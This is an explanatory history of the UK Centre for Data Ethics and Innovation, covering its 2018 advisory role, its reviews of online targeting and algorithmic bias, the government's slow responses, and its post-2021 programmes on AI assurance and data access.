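# The UK Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation: from advising ministers on data ethics to helping organisations adopt AI

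## An adviser to ministers, 2017 to 2020

The Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation (CDEI) was a UK government body concerned with how organisations use data and artificial intelligence (AI). Ministers set it up in 2018 to advise them on what rules those uses needed. In 2021 they gave it a more practical job, helping public bodies and companies to share data and adopt AI responsibly. They renamed it the Responsible Technology Adoption Unit (RTA) in February 2024 and split it up in January 2025. It never had the power to regulate a company, inspect a system or fine anybody, though commentators often called it a watchdog.

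The Chancellor announced the CDEI in the Autumn Budget of 2017. The British Academy recalled at the time that it and the Royal Society had called that June for a national body to steward the rules on data. The Budget promised a "world-first advisory body" that would "lay the foundations for AI adoption", as quoted by CSER, a research centre on existential risk.

The Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport (DCMS), the new body's parent department, opened a twelve-week consultation in June 2018. Its consultation paper, *Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation* (2018), said the CDEI "will not, itself, regulate the use of data and AI". Britain already had regulators for most of the sectors concerned, and DCMS thought any new powers should go to them.

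More than 100 organisations and individuals replied. DCMS's response that November, also titled *Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation* (2018), made the CDEI an advisory committee of the department, staffed by the department's civil servants. Roger Taylor chaired it, with a board of outside experts (later called the "advisory board"). DCMS also said it would eventually put the CDEI on a statutory footing, but it never did. An Act of Parliament would have fixed the CDEI's existence and duties, so that a minister alone could not remove them. The CDEI was small, with three staff in 2018, 46 by 2021, and an annual budget of £2.5 million in 2019/20, according to its review of its first two years, *Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation* (2021).

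### From advice to law

A theory of change is an account of how an organisation's activities should lead to the results it wants. The CDEI's first one follows from the functions and reporting rules that DCMS gave it:

1. The CDEI studies how organisations use data and AI, and finds risks and gaps in the law.
2. It agrees good practice with regulators, industry and public bodies, in the form of standards or codes of conduct.
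3. Where that is not enough, it publishes recommendations to the government.
4. The government replies within six months.
5. Ministers, Parliament or a regulator change the law, the regulations or the guidance, and organisations change what they do.

Much of this depended on ministers. It was up to them to give the reply, and a new law would usually need their backing as well as Parliament's approval. Independent regulators could change their own guidance without them, and organisations could change their own practice. Ministers also had a good deal of say over the CDEI's work. The chair had to agree each year's work programme with the Secretary of State, and in the October 2018 Budget the Chancellor chose the first two big subjects. The CDEI had no power to demand information, though DCMS had raised the possibility of adding one in a later law. For the time being, companies could choose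 what to tell it.

DCMS first proposed that the government reply to the CDEI once a year, but respondents objected that the technology moved too fast for that. DCMS then promised that the government would answer all "substantive recommendations" within six months of the CDEI making them, though ministers faced no penalty for missing the deadline.

Respondents also wanted the CDEI to report to Parliament. The Ada Lovelace Institute (2018), a research body on data and AI that the Nuffield Foundation was then setting up, hoped the CDEI would work with a select committee as well. The draft terms of reference had required the CDEI to report regularly to Parliament on whether the rules were adequate. The final terms replaced this requirement with an annual report to the Secretary of State, who would lay it before Parliament.

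### The 2018 argument over ethics and innovation

Most respondents supported the plan. Some businesses thought the proposals focused too much on ethics and neglected innovation, including the different needs of large and small firms. Charities, campaign groups and academics worried that the proposals favoured innovation over ethics. They saw a possible tension between the two aims, and doubted that a body with close links to industry could challenge unethical practice. A few respondents thought existing law was sufficient and saw no need for further guidance.

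DCMS answered that the two aims support each other, arguing that clear ethical guidelines give companies the confidence to innovate and that well-governed markets give citizens worthwhile services. But it accepted that the CDEI should watch for conflicts of interest, particularly over data sharing, and that the benefits and risks of data use fall on different people. It proposed that the CDEI bring the different interests together and look for solutions.

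This answers the businesses better than it answers the charities. Bringing people together does not settle what an adviser should recommend when a practice is both profitable and harmful. Under its terms of reference, the CDEI was to "appropriately balance" the two aims while bearing in mind the UK's attractiveness to investors. Still, the charities' fear did not come true in the CDEI's first formal recommendations, which called for statutory regulation of some of the world's largest technology companies.

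When the government launched the CDEI in the Commons, Liam Byrne, Labour's shadow digital minister, argued that a centre that only wrote voluntary codes would not stop hate speech, data breaches or algorithms that turn old injustices into new ones. He also criticised its lack of a statutory basis (UK Parliament, *World first Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation*, 2018).

### Online targeting

DCMS had suggested six themes for the CDEI's work: targeting, fairness, transparency, liability, access to data, and intellectual property. The first two were the most urgent, according to SCL's *Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation publishes interim reports on online targeting* (2019), and they became the subjects of the two commissioned reviews.

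Online targeting means analysing data about people to decide what each of them sees online. The CDEI's *Online targeting*, published on 4 February 2020, concentrated on personalised advertising and on the recommendation systems that choose posts, videos and search results. Both kinds of system predict how a person will react to an item, show the items most likely to get the desired reaction, record what the person does, and use that record to improve the next prediction.

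The CDEI drew on a summary of academic literature, an open call for evidence, interviews with platforms and a study of the powers of eight regulators. Its most original evidence was on public opinion. According to the CDEI, the polling company Ipsos MORI brought together 147 people in seven places for two days of discussion in the summer of 2019, and then surveyed about 2,200 adults. Only 7% of those surveyed expected that information about whom they interact with online could be used for targeting, and 36% believed they had meaningful control over targeting. When people in the discussion groups tried to change their settings on major platforms, most struggled to find and use the controls, and some failed altogether.

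But people did not want targeting stopped. Their approval depended on who was doing it and why. For example, 82% approved of the NHS targeting people to encourage flu jabs, while 19% approved of a gambling company targeting likely gamblers. When asked who should oversee these systems, 61% chose an independent regulator and 17% chose self-regulation.

The CDEI said the evidence on the harms of targeting was contested because the platforms held most of the data that could settle whether it damages mental health or polarises politics. It therefore proposed no specific restrictions on targeting, but asked for ways to hold companies to account and to find out what was happening.

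The main proposal was that the government's planned online harms regulator should write a code of practice on targeting. Under the code, platforms would assess the risks of their systems, document their decisions and explain them. The regulator would also have powers to obtain information and send in independent experts, a remit that included advertising, and a duty to protect free expression and privacy.

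The CDEI also wanted the regulator to be able to compel platforms to open data to academic researchers. Social Science One, a voluntary partnership between Facebook and academics launched in 2018, had disappointed largely because Facebook, citing privacy, did not supply data it had agreed to provide. Under the CDEI's scheme, an independent body would judge each research proposal, researchers would need ethical approval from their own institutions, and platforms could appeal.

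Platforms would also have to keep public archives of three kinds of advert. The archives would let journalists and opponents check the claims in political adverts. Figures on who saw each advert could reveal unlawful discrimination in adverts for jobs, credit and housing, and could show whether children were seeing adverts for products such as alcohol and gambling.

### Bias in algorithmic decisions

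In June 2020 the CDEI published its AI Barometer, an analysis of the opportunities, risks and governance problems of AI and data use in five sectors. Its second commissioned review, delayed by the pandemic, followed on 27 November. Algorithms had become front-page news that summer, when school exams were cancelled and the use of an algorithm in awarding grades caused a public row.

The CDEI's *Review into bias in algorithmic decision-making* (2020) dealt with decisions that can seriously affect a person's life and that an algorithm makes or informs. By bias it meant a systematic skew that produces unfair outcomes. The CDEI held an open call for evidence, interviewed companies in finance and recruitment, and commissioned outside work: the Royal United Services Institute, a defence and security think tank, studied policing, and the technology company Faculty studied technical methods of reducing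 bias. It found the four sectors in very different states:

- In recruitment, the use of algorithmic tools was growing fast. Employers were fairly good at collecting data on outcomes, but had no clear and consistent understanding of how to use the tools well.
- Financial services had long experience of using data for decisions such as credit scoring, and the clearest regulation of the four. Firms disagreed on how to test for bias.
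- Police forces in the UK had very few such tools in operation. Many bodies had a part in overseeing them, and none had the authority or resources to take charge.
- Local authorities were mostly at an early stage, and poor data held them back. Some groups appear in council records more than others, which can skew predictions about them.

Two findings applied across the sectors. The evidence was unclear on whether algorithms carry more or less risk of bias than the people they replace, so the CDEI argued for judging the whole decision process, not only the software. It also found that organisations often lacked the data to check themselves for bias. Many wrongly believed that data protection law barred them from collecting or using data on protected characteristics, the traits, such as race and sex, on which the Equality Act 2010 prohibits discrimination.

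The CDEI then made seventeen recommendations. The strongest would require public bodies to publish information about any algorithm that significantly influences significant decisions about individuals. They would have to explain why they chose it, what type it is, how they use it and what they have done to ensure fair treatment. The CDEI also asked the government to write minimum ethical standards into public contracts, give local authorities national guidance, and clarify what the Equality Act requires of organisations that use algorithms. It asked the Home Office to define who was responsible for data analytics in policing. It also expected a larger market for what it later called AI assurance, which means testing, auditing, certifying or otherwise checking an AI system so that others can judge whether to trust it.

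It did not ask for a new regulator or new primary legislation to deal with bias. There was little case law, and the CDEI wanted to clarify existing law before changing it. A recent judgment suggested that existing law had some force. The Court of Appeal had found that South Wales Police broke its equality duty by failing to check whether its facial recognition software was biased, even though nobody had shown that it was. The CDEI said the government should consider new regulations or amending the Act if guidance proved inadequate.

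One of the review's three independent advisers, the head of the Institute for the Future of Work (IFOW), thought this too weak and said so on the day of publication, in the Ada Lovelace Institute's *Accountability for algorithms* (2020). The adviser first criticised the terms of reference, in which the government had asked about "bias", a word that people associate with individual prejudice. The adviser thought the larger problem was that systems trained on data from an unequal society compound its inequalities, whether or not anyone is prejudiced. A longer version, IFOW's *Reviewing bias is welcome, but stopping the amplification of historic inequalities* (2020), sets out this argument in more detail. The adviser supported the findings and praised the CDEI for wanting organisations to act before harm occurs, but thought that voluntary guidance had not worked and that more of it would not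 help. The adviser proposed an Accountability for Algorithms Act, and also regretted that the transparency duty covered only the public sector.

The critic is only partly right about the scope of the review. The CDEI did say that algorithmic bias cannot be separated from biased decisions in general, and it discussed how data can perpetuate old inequalities. The main disagreement is over whether guidance changes behaviour, and one of the CDEI's own recommendations supports the critic's view. The CDEI asked the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the data protection regulator, to find out why recruiters were not consistently applying existing guidance.

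### The reply of July 2021

The government had to respond on targeting by 4 August 2020 and on bias by 27 May 2021. Oliver Dowden, the Secretary of State, responded on both in a single letter to Taylor dated 1 July 2021, almost eleven months late on targeting and five weeks late on bias.

Dowden (2021) pointed to policy papers that had touched on the targeting advice in the meantime. The earliest was an August 2020 consultation on "digital imprints", labels showing who is behind online campaign material. The fullest was the government's December 2020 response on online harms. These were partial answers at best, because each belonged to a wider policy and none addressed the CDEI's recommendations one by one. Dowden named no earlier formal reply. The 2021 letter does not address them one by one either, although DCMS had promised in 2018 that the government would say whether it endorsed each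 piece of advice. The letter's two appendices are "updates" on what departments and regulators were doing.

The position on targeting can be inferred from the UK government's *Appendix B* (2021), which describes the draft Online Safety Bill of May 2021. Parliament passed a changed version of the bill in 2023.

| What the CDEI advised | The government's position in July 2021 | Result |
|---|---|---|
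| A regulator to oversee recommendation systems, with a focus on companies' processes | Ofcom, the communications regulator, to enforce risk assessments that take in algorithms, with fines of up to £18 million or 10% of turnover, whichever is higher | In the draft bill |
| Powers to obtain information and use outside experts | Both granted to Ofcom | In the draft bill |
| A code of practice on targeting | Ofcom to write codes, not necessarily one on targeting | Partly taken up |
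| Advertising within the regime | Excluded, with a separate programme to examine it | Left out |
| Power to compel data access for researchers | Ofcom to report on the access researchers have, and able to issue guidance | Reduced to a study |
| Compulsory public archives of adverts | Voluntary archives of political adverts welcomed | Welcomed only |
| Formal coordination between regulators | A joint forum set up by the regulators | In practice |
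| A code for public bodies that use targeting | General guidance on automated decisions | Partly taken up |

In its two-year review, the CDEI wrote that the draft bill had adopted the "spirit" of its recommendations. That is fair for the areas it was referring to, which were oversight of targeting on social media, a focus on systems, information powers and coordination. It is not accurate for the recommendations as a whole, because the bill left out personalised advertising, one of the two kinds of targeting the CDEI had studied, and gave researchers no right to data.

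It is harder to tell how much of the agreement was due to the CDEI. Dowden wrote that its work had significantly informed online safety policy, and officials saw its evidence while they were drafting. But the government had been planning an online harms regulator before the CDEI reported, so some of the agreement probably arose because two teams in the same department were thinking along similar lines.

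The bias review had led to less action. Dowden reported no new legislation in response to any of its seventeen recommendations, though some work had started. The Department for Education had commissioned the CDEI to draft guidance for councils on data analytics in children's social care, one of the many services the CDEI had in mind. The government's purchasing agency had introduced a scheme for buying AI that set ethical requirements for suppliers. The Equality and Human Rights Commission was writing guidance on AI for public bodies, but not for private employers.

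Dowden responded to the proposed mandatory transparency duty by offering a pilot of "algorithmic transparency measures", but did not say whether they would be compulsory. The pilot produced the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS), a template for public bodies to publish what an algorithmic tool does and how they use it. A subgroup of a working group of 32 regulators and other organisations would discuss how to take several other recommendations forward. There was no answer to the request to the Home Office about policing, or to a proposal to open the national statistics office's secure data service to more organisations that wanted to test for bias.

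The government published its letter responding to the recommendations on 5 July 2021, the same day as the CDEI's two-year review. Taylor and the first board, who had made the recommendations, were finishing their terms that month.

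## The 2021 decision: delivery work in place of legal independence

When Taylor left in July 2021, ministers had still not said whether they would keep their 2018 promise to put the CDEI on a statutory footing. On 10 September, John Whittingdale, the DCMS minister for media and data, told Parliament in a written statement that the government was "not planning" to legislate "at this time". The CDEI would have a new board, and its new main task would be to put the government's data and AI policy into practice. The one reason Whittingdale gave for refusing the statutory footing was that the CDEI's existing status as an expert committee was adequate for this work.

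### The promise of a law

In 2018 DCMS had called a statutory footing the best way to secure the CDEI's long-term credibility, accountability and effectiveness. Many respondents to its consultation agreed and expected a law to give the centre independence and authority. A smaller number feared it would confuse the regulatory landscape. Most thought the law should wait until the CDEI had tried out its functions, so DCMS treated the first phase as interim and asked the CDEI to work out what powers it would need.

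According to the *Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation Minutes* for 12 June 2019, CDEI staff were preparing for the move to legal independence and had drafted a short paper on smart speakers. Only the companies that made and sold the speakers could provide some of the information staff wanted about how the devices collect and share data. The board noted that the paper could be an example of why the CDEI needed powers to obtain information.

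In July 2019 Erika Lewis, a DCMS official, joined the discussion. The board told Lewis that it would rather be part of an early bill than wait for a better opportunity, because the problems were urgent. Lewis replied that the department would need a detailed proposal on remit, responsibilities and powers, and advised the CDEI to take legal advice. The CDEI minutes also record that members thought the centre should demonstrate its impact in the meantime to strengthen the case, though the CDEI wanted powers partly so that it could do better work.

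In February 2020, the Committee on Standards in Public Life, which advises the Prime Minister on standards of conduct, recommended against a new AI regulator in *Artificial Intelligence and Public Standards* (2020). It argued that existing regulators should deal with AI in their own fields, helped by a central body that would look for gaps in the rules and advise both them and the government. The Committee wanted the CDEI to be that body, but found that it did not yet have a clearly defined purpose. It asked the government to clarify this purpose quickly and then put the CDEI on an independent statutory footing. It also wanted public bodies to publish compulsory assessments of the impact of their AI systems, in a form set by the CDEI.

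The government took fifteen months to reply. DCMS's *Government Response to the Committee on Standards in Public Life’s 2020 Report* (2021) said that advice on the CDEI's functions and governance "will go to ministers" in April 2021, although the response was dated 19 May. On regulatory gaps, DCMS pointed to a new forum of three regulators and the larger working group on AI. These could help regulators coordinate, but neither was the independent central adviser the Committee had asked for.

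The Committee on Standards in Public Life had seen clarifying the CDEI's purpose as a step towards a statutory footing. Ministers clarified the purpose in September 2021, but gave it as the reason for not putting the CDEI on a statutory footing. The Committee (2023) told a House of Lords inquiry that the CDEI's specific functions remained unclear. The CDEI's description of itself no longer mentioned finding areas that needed guidelines or regulation, and the Committee thought this might leave a significant gap.

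### How the job changed

The CDEI had begun to change its work before ministers consulted anybody about the change. In the first months of the pandemic, some of its staff went on secondment to NHSX, the health service's technology unit, and it advised on the contact-tracing app. By the board meeting of 27 May 2020, staff were separating "partnership work" from the longer policy reviews in their plans for the year. The CDEI minutes also show the board preparing its case for the autumn Spending Review, in which the Treasury sets departments' budgets. Members discussed the need to show how the CDEI could contribute to national priorities such as economic recovery and leaving the EU. They also discussed how to balance independence with closeness to government, but recorded no conclusion.

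The formal proposal came in September 2020 in the National Data Strategy, the government's plan for the use of data in the economy and public services. The UK government's *UK National Data Strategy consultation* asked whether people agreed with three functions for the CDEI:

- AI monitoring, which meant watching new uses of the technology, barriers to ethical innovation and public attitudes.
- Partnership working, which meant helping public and private organisations with specific problems and passing on the methods that worked.
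- Piloting and testing possible interventions in technology, with more practical and technical support than the CDEI had given before.

The first of these continued existing work. The list did not include recommending changes in law and policy to ministers, the function on which the old theory of change depended.

In the strategy, the UK government said it would consider whether a statutory footing "would enhance these functions". This test differed from the one in 2018, when the reasons for a law had been credibility and accountability. An organisation that helps willing partners has little need for legal powers, so the choice of functions largely settled whether the CDEI would get a statutory footing.

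The campaign group medConfidential (2020), which works on the privacy of medical records, wanted a different reform. It proposed restructuring the CDEI to include lay members, so that government would hear from a wider range of people. It also wanted to move sponsorship of the data protection regulator out of DCMS, arguing that a department that promotes data use should not oversee the body that judges that use.

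Two DCMS officials presented the strategy to the CDEI's board on 26 November 2020. The minutes record members' concern about "the general omission of 'ethics' as a concept in the strategy", and their advice that DCMS give ethics a clearer focus and a specific role. In the strategy, the government had promised to promote its Data Ethics Framework and had listed "ethical" among six qualities of responsible data use. But none of the strategy's five missions was about ethics. They covered subjects such as the value of data to the economy and its flow across borders. The omission mattered to the CDEI's future because the CDEI was taking its new functions from the strategy.

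At the same meeting the board learned that DCMS and the CDEI would hire consultants to clarify the centre's role. The consultants presented their first findings on 27 January 2021, after a visit from Dowden, who saw "a key role" for the CDEI in delivering the strategy. They suggested the centre would have more impact if it concentrated on particular topics instead of trying to cover every use of data. CDEI staff reported that stakeholders in a survey thought the centre did good work but were unsure of its status and role.

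According to the CDEI minutes, some board members still argued for a statutory body, perhaps answerable to Parliament, because this would give it permanence and authority. The board also wanted to balance helping organisations outside Whitehall with advising the government on the big issues. Members could put these views to the consultants and discussed sending DCMS a joint statement too. But the consultants' recommendations went to DCMS, which was also running the appointments to the next board.

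The government published its response to the consultation on 18 May 2021. The minister said the 282 submissions confirmed that the strategy's framework was "fit for purpose" (UK Parliament, 2021). According to the CDEI's two-year review, the government's response reported strong support for the centre's work and proposed functions, and a wish for more clarity about its projects. The government promised to work closely with the CDEI on new ways of building trust in data use. But it was still recruiting a new chair and a "refreshed board", and would give details of the centre's future role when it announced the appointments (Computer Weekly, *Government response to National Data Strategy consultation*). Six days later, CDEI staff welcomed the promise of joint work but were still waiting for DCMS to announce a decision on the centre's functions and statutory status (CDEI, 2021).

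By then the new model was already running. On 20 May staff had shown the board a work programme in three parts: data sharing, innovation in the public sector, and AI assurance. They also described "a closer relationship with DCMS". In his September statement, Whittingdale gave this programme ministerial approval, citing the consultation and an internal review in support.

### The new theory of change

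The CDEI described the new approach in several places, including a blog post of December 2020 and CDEI's *Enabling trustworthy innovation to thrive in the UK* (2021), which it published on the day of Whittingdale's statement. Together they give a sequence like this:

1. The CDEI chooses a partner, such as a department, a police force or a trade body, with a real project that fits the government's priorities.
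2. It studies the project and finds out what the public and outside experts expect of it.
3. The CDEI and the partner design a way of governing the data or AI involved, and test it in the project.
4. They identify what is holding the project back, such as confusion about the law or a lack of public trust, and try to remove it.
5. The CDEI compares its projects and works out which methods other organisations could copy.
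6. It spreads those methods through guidance, standards and a market for AI assurance.

Taylor explained the idea of a market for independent checks by comparing AI to a drug. A person can find out whether a bicycle works by riding it, but a patient cannot judge a medicine just by taking it. Somebody has to collect evidence, which is most useful when everyone collects it to the same standard. Taylor thought that buyers of AI needed such evidence too, and that agreed standards would help them tell useful products from "snake oil". If so, companies would pay for independent checks to help sell their products, even where the law did not require them to.

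The two models compare as follows.

| | From 2018 | From September 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Main task | Find gaps in the rules and recommend changes | Help organisations put data and AI policy into practice |
| Main audience | Ministers and regulators | Public bodies, companies and trade bodies |
| Reporting line | To the Secretary of State, with an annual report for Parliament | Through DCMS, with no separate report to Parliament |
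| Measure of success | Whether the government acted on recommendations | Objectives and metrics for each project |

The CDEI's advisory work could stall when ministers did not act. Delivery work depended on them less, because a council or company could change its own practice at once. But with 46 staff, the CDEI could work with only a few partners, so most of the benefit had to come from other organisations copying methods they had not helped develop, which they were not obliged to do. The measures of success made it harder to judge whether this happened, because a project could meet its objectives without having any effect elsewhere.

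### The case for delivery

The CDEI, then still part of DCMS, made the case for the change in its two-year review of July 2021. In 2018 many people working on data ethics were writing principles. By 2021 there were dozens of sets, which largely agreed with one another, and more than 50 countries had adopted those of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD). But organisations lacked knowledge of how to apply such principles. The CDEI found that the people responsible for data in local authorities cared about governing it well but struggled to turn theoretical frameworks into practical steps.

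Taylor (2021), in *Reflections from Roger Taylor*, put it more strongly: "The delivery is the policy". His example was a data trust, an institution that looks after data on behalf of other people. He argued that a policy of encouraging data trusts has little value until somebody sets one up for a particular purpose. He also objected to treating governance as something added on top of innovation, because uncertainty about what good governance looks like is a major reason organisations hold back from using AI.

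Taylor was less happy with how the government chose its projects. Only 8% of people in the CDEI's surveys believed they personally benefited from the government's use of data about them. He thought one reason was that the government tended to use data on the most difficult and contentious problems, such as predictive policing and child protection, when it could be helping people to find training or manage their pensions. The same criticism could be made of the CDEI's own partnerships, which included work with Police Scotland and the Ministry of Defence and a project on data analytics in children's social care. Mistakes in those areas could do serious harm, and ethical advice was most needed there, but success was unlikely to make the public feel better about government data use.

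He also believed that the UK had "lost ground". In 2019 it had set out to lead the world debate on managing AI, but since then support had grown, led by the EU, for general AI laws and new AI regulators. Taylor still preferred the British plan, in which each sector's regulator takes the lead with support from a central expert body, but he thought the UK had done too little to show that it worked. The pandemic, Brexit and a change of government had drawn attention away, and responsibility was spread over several departments without agreed national priorities. He recommended an approach closer to Singapore's, where the government picks priority areas and organises its funding, purchasing and rules around them.

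So Taylor wanted practical projects partly to provide evidence for a way of regulating AI in which the CDEI would advise the regulators. Whittingdale included the practical projects in his statement but did not mention advice to regulators.

There was a good case for practical work, strengthened by the slow replies to the CDEI's two policy reviews, but the CDEI could have done that work on a statutory footing, since statutory bodies can run pilots too. The government's own strategy included an example of a body that had gained statutory powers, the National Data Guardian. It began in 2014 as a champion for patients on the use of health data, and since 2019 has had the power to issue guidance that public bodies must take into account. Taylor did not argue for or against a statutory footing in his parting advice. Whittingdale said, without elaborating, that the CDEI did not need one.

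### Bristol and the right to say stop

A project with Bristol City Council had already shown one difficulty with partnership, which was that the partners could have different aims. The council wanted to carry out ambitious plans for its data without losing residents' trust, while CDEI staff were using the project to test a "trust matrix" from their 2020 report on public sector data sharing.

They presented the work to the board in November 2020, at the same meeting that discussed the missing ethics. The board asked to see a version with stronger recommendations before the report went to the council. Members then discussed whether working with an organisation meant endorsing all the aims and methods of its projects. The minutes record no agreed answer, but members wanted the CDEI to be robust in its advice and thought it might even have to advise a partner to halt a project. They also recognised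 that many of the CDEI's projects would raise hard ethical questions, and that it could help by challenging partners constructively.

The CDEI could therefore advise Bristol to stop but had no power to make it do so. In a blog post the following month, it said that it did not "dictate what partners do". Its policy reviews had put some pressure on the government, which had promised to answer them, but partners had made no such promise. The CDEI could publish its criticisms of a partner or stop working with it, but either might make the next partner harder to find. In May 2021 the outgoing board suggested that future members could help to attract commissions from potential partners (CDEI minutes), which would give the centre another reason to stay on good terms with them.

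Partnership did have an advantage, because an adviser inside a project can see plans while they are still easy to change and can learn things that an outside reviewer without legal powers might never find out. In this way, it partly substituted for the information powers that the board had wanted in 2019. But it gave the CDEI access only to organisations that invited it in, and not, for example, to a smart speaker company that did not want to disclose its data practices.

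### What changed in September 2021

Under Whittingdale's statement, the CDEI no longer had to report to Parliament separately from DCMS, and Parliament would scrutinise it like any other part of the department. Whittingdale did not say whether the government would still answer the CDEI's recommendations within six months.

The board's role and membership also changed. CDEI's March 2019 strategy had described the organisation as "led by an independent board of experts" (CDEI, 2019). The new advisory board was to support projects and help shape the work programme. Four of its twelve members came from the old board, including Edwina Dunn, who became interim chair while the search for a permanent one continued. Those who left included Steven Croft, a bishop, and Luciano Floridi, whose expertise the board had particularly valued when it worked on ethical principles in 2019. The new members included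 technical specialists and people with experience of law, industry and public services.

Most of the work carried on as before. The projects with Bristol, Police Scotland and the Ministry of Defence and the programme on AI assurance had all begun in 2020. Felicity Burch, the executive director who would run the new phase, had been due to start in August.

Although the CDEI did not get the law it had been promised, its annual budget rose from £2.5 million in 2019/20 to £4.5 million in 2021/22.

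## What the delivery programmes produced

After 2021 the CDEI worked mainly on AI assurance, access to data, and openness about the algorithms that public bodies use. The evidence that this work changed what other organisations did is much stronger for some programmes than for others.

### AI assurance

Taylor had argued that buyers of AI needed independent evidence about what they were buying. In a CDEI survey of businesses, more than a fifth of those that planned to introduce AI said uncertainty about regulation and legal responsibility was a barrier. In December 2021 the CDEI published *The roadmap to an effective AI assurance ecosystem*, a plan for a market that could supply such evidence. It divided the buyer's difficulty into an information problem (finding out whether a system is trustworthy) and a communication problem (passing on the evidence in a form the buyer can use).

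The CDEI took its solution from fields such as financial auditing and food safety. Standards bodies would agree how to measure things like bias. Independent firms would test AI systems against those standards, and accreditation bodies would check that the firms were competent. A buyer could then rely on a certificate without understanding the test, and would be more willing to adopt AI. The CDEI wanted a thriving market of this kind within five years, by December 2026. It hoped the market would grow like British cyber security, which employed 43,000 people full-time in 2019 and contributed nearly £4 billion to the economy.

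Such a market is hard to start. A certificate is worth little without an agreed standard behind it, few customers will pay for certificates of doubtful worth, and nobody has much reason to accredit firms that have few customers. According to the CDEI, standards, demand and accreditation were all weak in 2021. Many bodies were writing AI standards, but often not the kind a checker could use. The firms selling assurance mostly served developers. Demand was limited and concentrated on issues that could damage a company's reputation.

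The CDEI's delivery work made AI assurance easier for organisations that already wanted it. The CDEI published a guide to assurance techniques, helped a recruitment trade body write guidance on data-driven hiring tools, and worked on the rules for self-driving vehicles. It then surveyed and interviewed companies in recruitment, finance and automated vehicles, three sectors with very different risks. *From Roadmap to Reality* (2022) reported that companies wanted to know where to find good guidance. In response, the CDEI collected case studies with techUK, the technology industry's trade body, and published them in a portfolio of assurance techniques. In early 2024 it published an *Introduction to AI Assurance*, which covered methods such as model cards, which are short standardised descriptions of AI models.

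The CDEI also tried to increase the supply of tools through the Fairness Innovation Challenge, a grant competition it ran with the ICO and the Equality and Human Rights Commission. The competition covered "statistical, human and structural bias", according to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), the CDEI's parent department from 2023. This was a broader idea of bias than the one IFOW had criticised in the terms of reference for the 2020 review. The challenge was still under way after the CDEI became the RTA in February 2024. The grants could fund tools but not guarantee buyers, and demand was weaker than supply in this market.

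The government continued the programme after splitting up the RTA. In 2025 it published a roadmap for "trusted third-party" assurance, meaning checks by firms independent of the developer. DSIT's *AI Opportunities Action Plan* (2026), a progress update, lists a new Centre for AI Measurement at the National Physical Laboratory and an £11 million innovation fund due to open for applications that spring. In June 2026 a consortium chaired by BCS, the professional body for computing, began work with DSIT's support. It has a year to write a voluntary code of ethics for people who work in assurance, set out the skills they need, and establish what information they need from clients. A certification scheme could follow, probably starting with auditors.

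Much of this was in the CDEI's plan for 2021/22, which covered a forum on accreditation and possible pilots with professional bodies, including BCS. Almost five years later, techUK, which supports the programme, reported in *DSIT's AI Assurance Roadmap Takes its Next Step* (2026) that organisations wanted assurance but that there was not yet a profession able to deliver it credibly. There was still no agreed description of the skills required and no body to set standards. The CDEI's five-year aim has therefore been only partly met.

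The market has grown, however. According to techUK, it was worth more than £1 billion in 2024 and employed over 12,000 people, and it could reach nearly £19 billion by 2035 in the right conditions. These figures cover only the sellers, so they do not show whether certificates led buyers to adopt more AI or whether the checks improved the systems. It is also unclear how much of the growth was due to the CDEI, since more organisations were using AI anyway.

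According to techUK, companies buy assurance because investors ask for evidence before putting money in, insurers consider it when deciding on cover, and purchasing teams are starting to write it into contracts. It says demand is also growing in highly regulated fields such as defence, finance and health. In each case, somebody can withhold something the company wants. Benefit claimants and job applicants rejected by an algorithm have no such power, so a voluntary market will tend to neglect the risks to them unless a regulator or public buyer insists on checks. The CDEI partly recognised this limit to its voluntary market in 2021, when it said that it expected regulators to drive demand and that British exporters would have to show compliance with the EU's planned AI Act.

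### Access to data

The CDEI's *Introducing our responsible data access work programme* (2022) cited a survey in which 86% of vendors of AI and data-driven technology named data-related factors as clear barriers to innovation, mainly fragmented data, poor quality and a lack of available data. Vendors have a commercial interest in easier access to data, so their answers are not neutral evidence. But the CDEI thought that confusion about the legal and ethical conditions for using a dataset was also bad for the public, because a responsible company that cannot work them out may give up while an irresponsible one goes ahead.

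The programme that the CDEI launched in June 2022 had three immediate tasks. It would promote privacy-enhancing technologies, which let people analyse or share data while limiting what the data reveals about individuals. It would work on a problem left over from the bias review, which was how companies could obtain data on race, sex and disability to test their systems for bias. And it would help the business department design trustworthy "Smart Data" schemes, which let customers share the data a company holds about them with other providers.

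Some of the groundwork dated from 2021, when the CDEI studied data intermediaries, organisations that manage how data holders share data with those who want to use it. It tried out the idea in the Online Safety Data Initiative, a £2.6 million government project planned to last 15 months. Companies that build software to detect illegal and harmful content need examples of such content to train it, and the industry had told the government that getting them was its biggest obstacle. The project was meant to test ways of giving developers access to good datasets. The CDEI ran the project's independent advisory group and considered which form of governance would open up the data while keeping the public's trust.

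The CDEI also collected examples of privacy-enhancing technologies in use and wrote a guide to adopting them. It found that organisations held back because they lacked awareness and expertise, had poorly organised data, feared the cost, were unsure what regulators would accept, or thought the technology immature.

The prize challenges that the UK ran with the United States dealt mostly with the last of these. One concerned financial crime. A payment network has records of money moving between banks, while each bank has information about its own customers that the network lacks. A model trained on both should be better at spotting suspicious payments, but pooling the records would expose the finances of millions of innocent people. The challenge was built around federated learning, in which each organisation trains the model on its own records and shares only the resulting adjustments. Because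 those adjustments can still reveal something about individuals, the teams had to add further protection, for example by encrypting them or adding random noise. Too much noise makes the model worse at finding crime, so a good entry had to balance privacy against accuracy.

The teams worked with artificial data. A winning entry could show that a method was technically promising, but a bank that wanted to use it would still have to satisfy its lawyers, its regulator and the other banks. Better privacy technology also does not address fragmented or poor-quality data, which were two of the three main complaints in the vendor survey.

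Later evidence suggests that the wider problem remained. *Use of AI in Government* (2025), by the Public Accounts Committee, a group of MPs that examines government spending, cites a survey of 87 government bodies by the National Audit Office (NAO), which audits public spending. In the survey, 62% named access to good-quality data as a barrier to using AI. The committee called the barriers to data sharing "persistent and long-standing". The two surveys cannot show a trend, because the CDEI had asked vendors and the NAO asked public bodies. The government's old computer systems were also a large part of the problem, and a body of the CDEI's size could not fairly be expected to repair them.

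Smart Data made the most visible progress of the three tasks. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 gave the government new powers to set up Smart Data schemes, and DSIT reported that it was investing £36 million in them. The CDEI had advised on what would make the schemes trustworthy, but the business department was responsible for the policy.

### Algorithmic transparency

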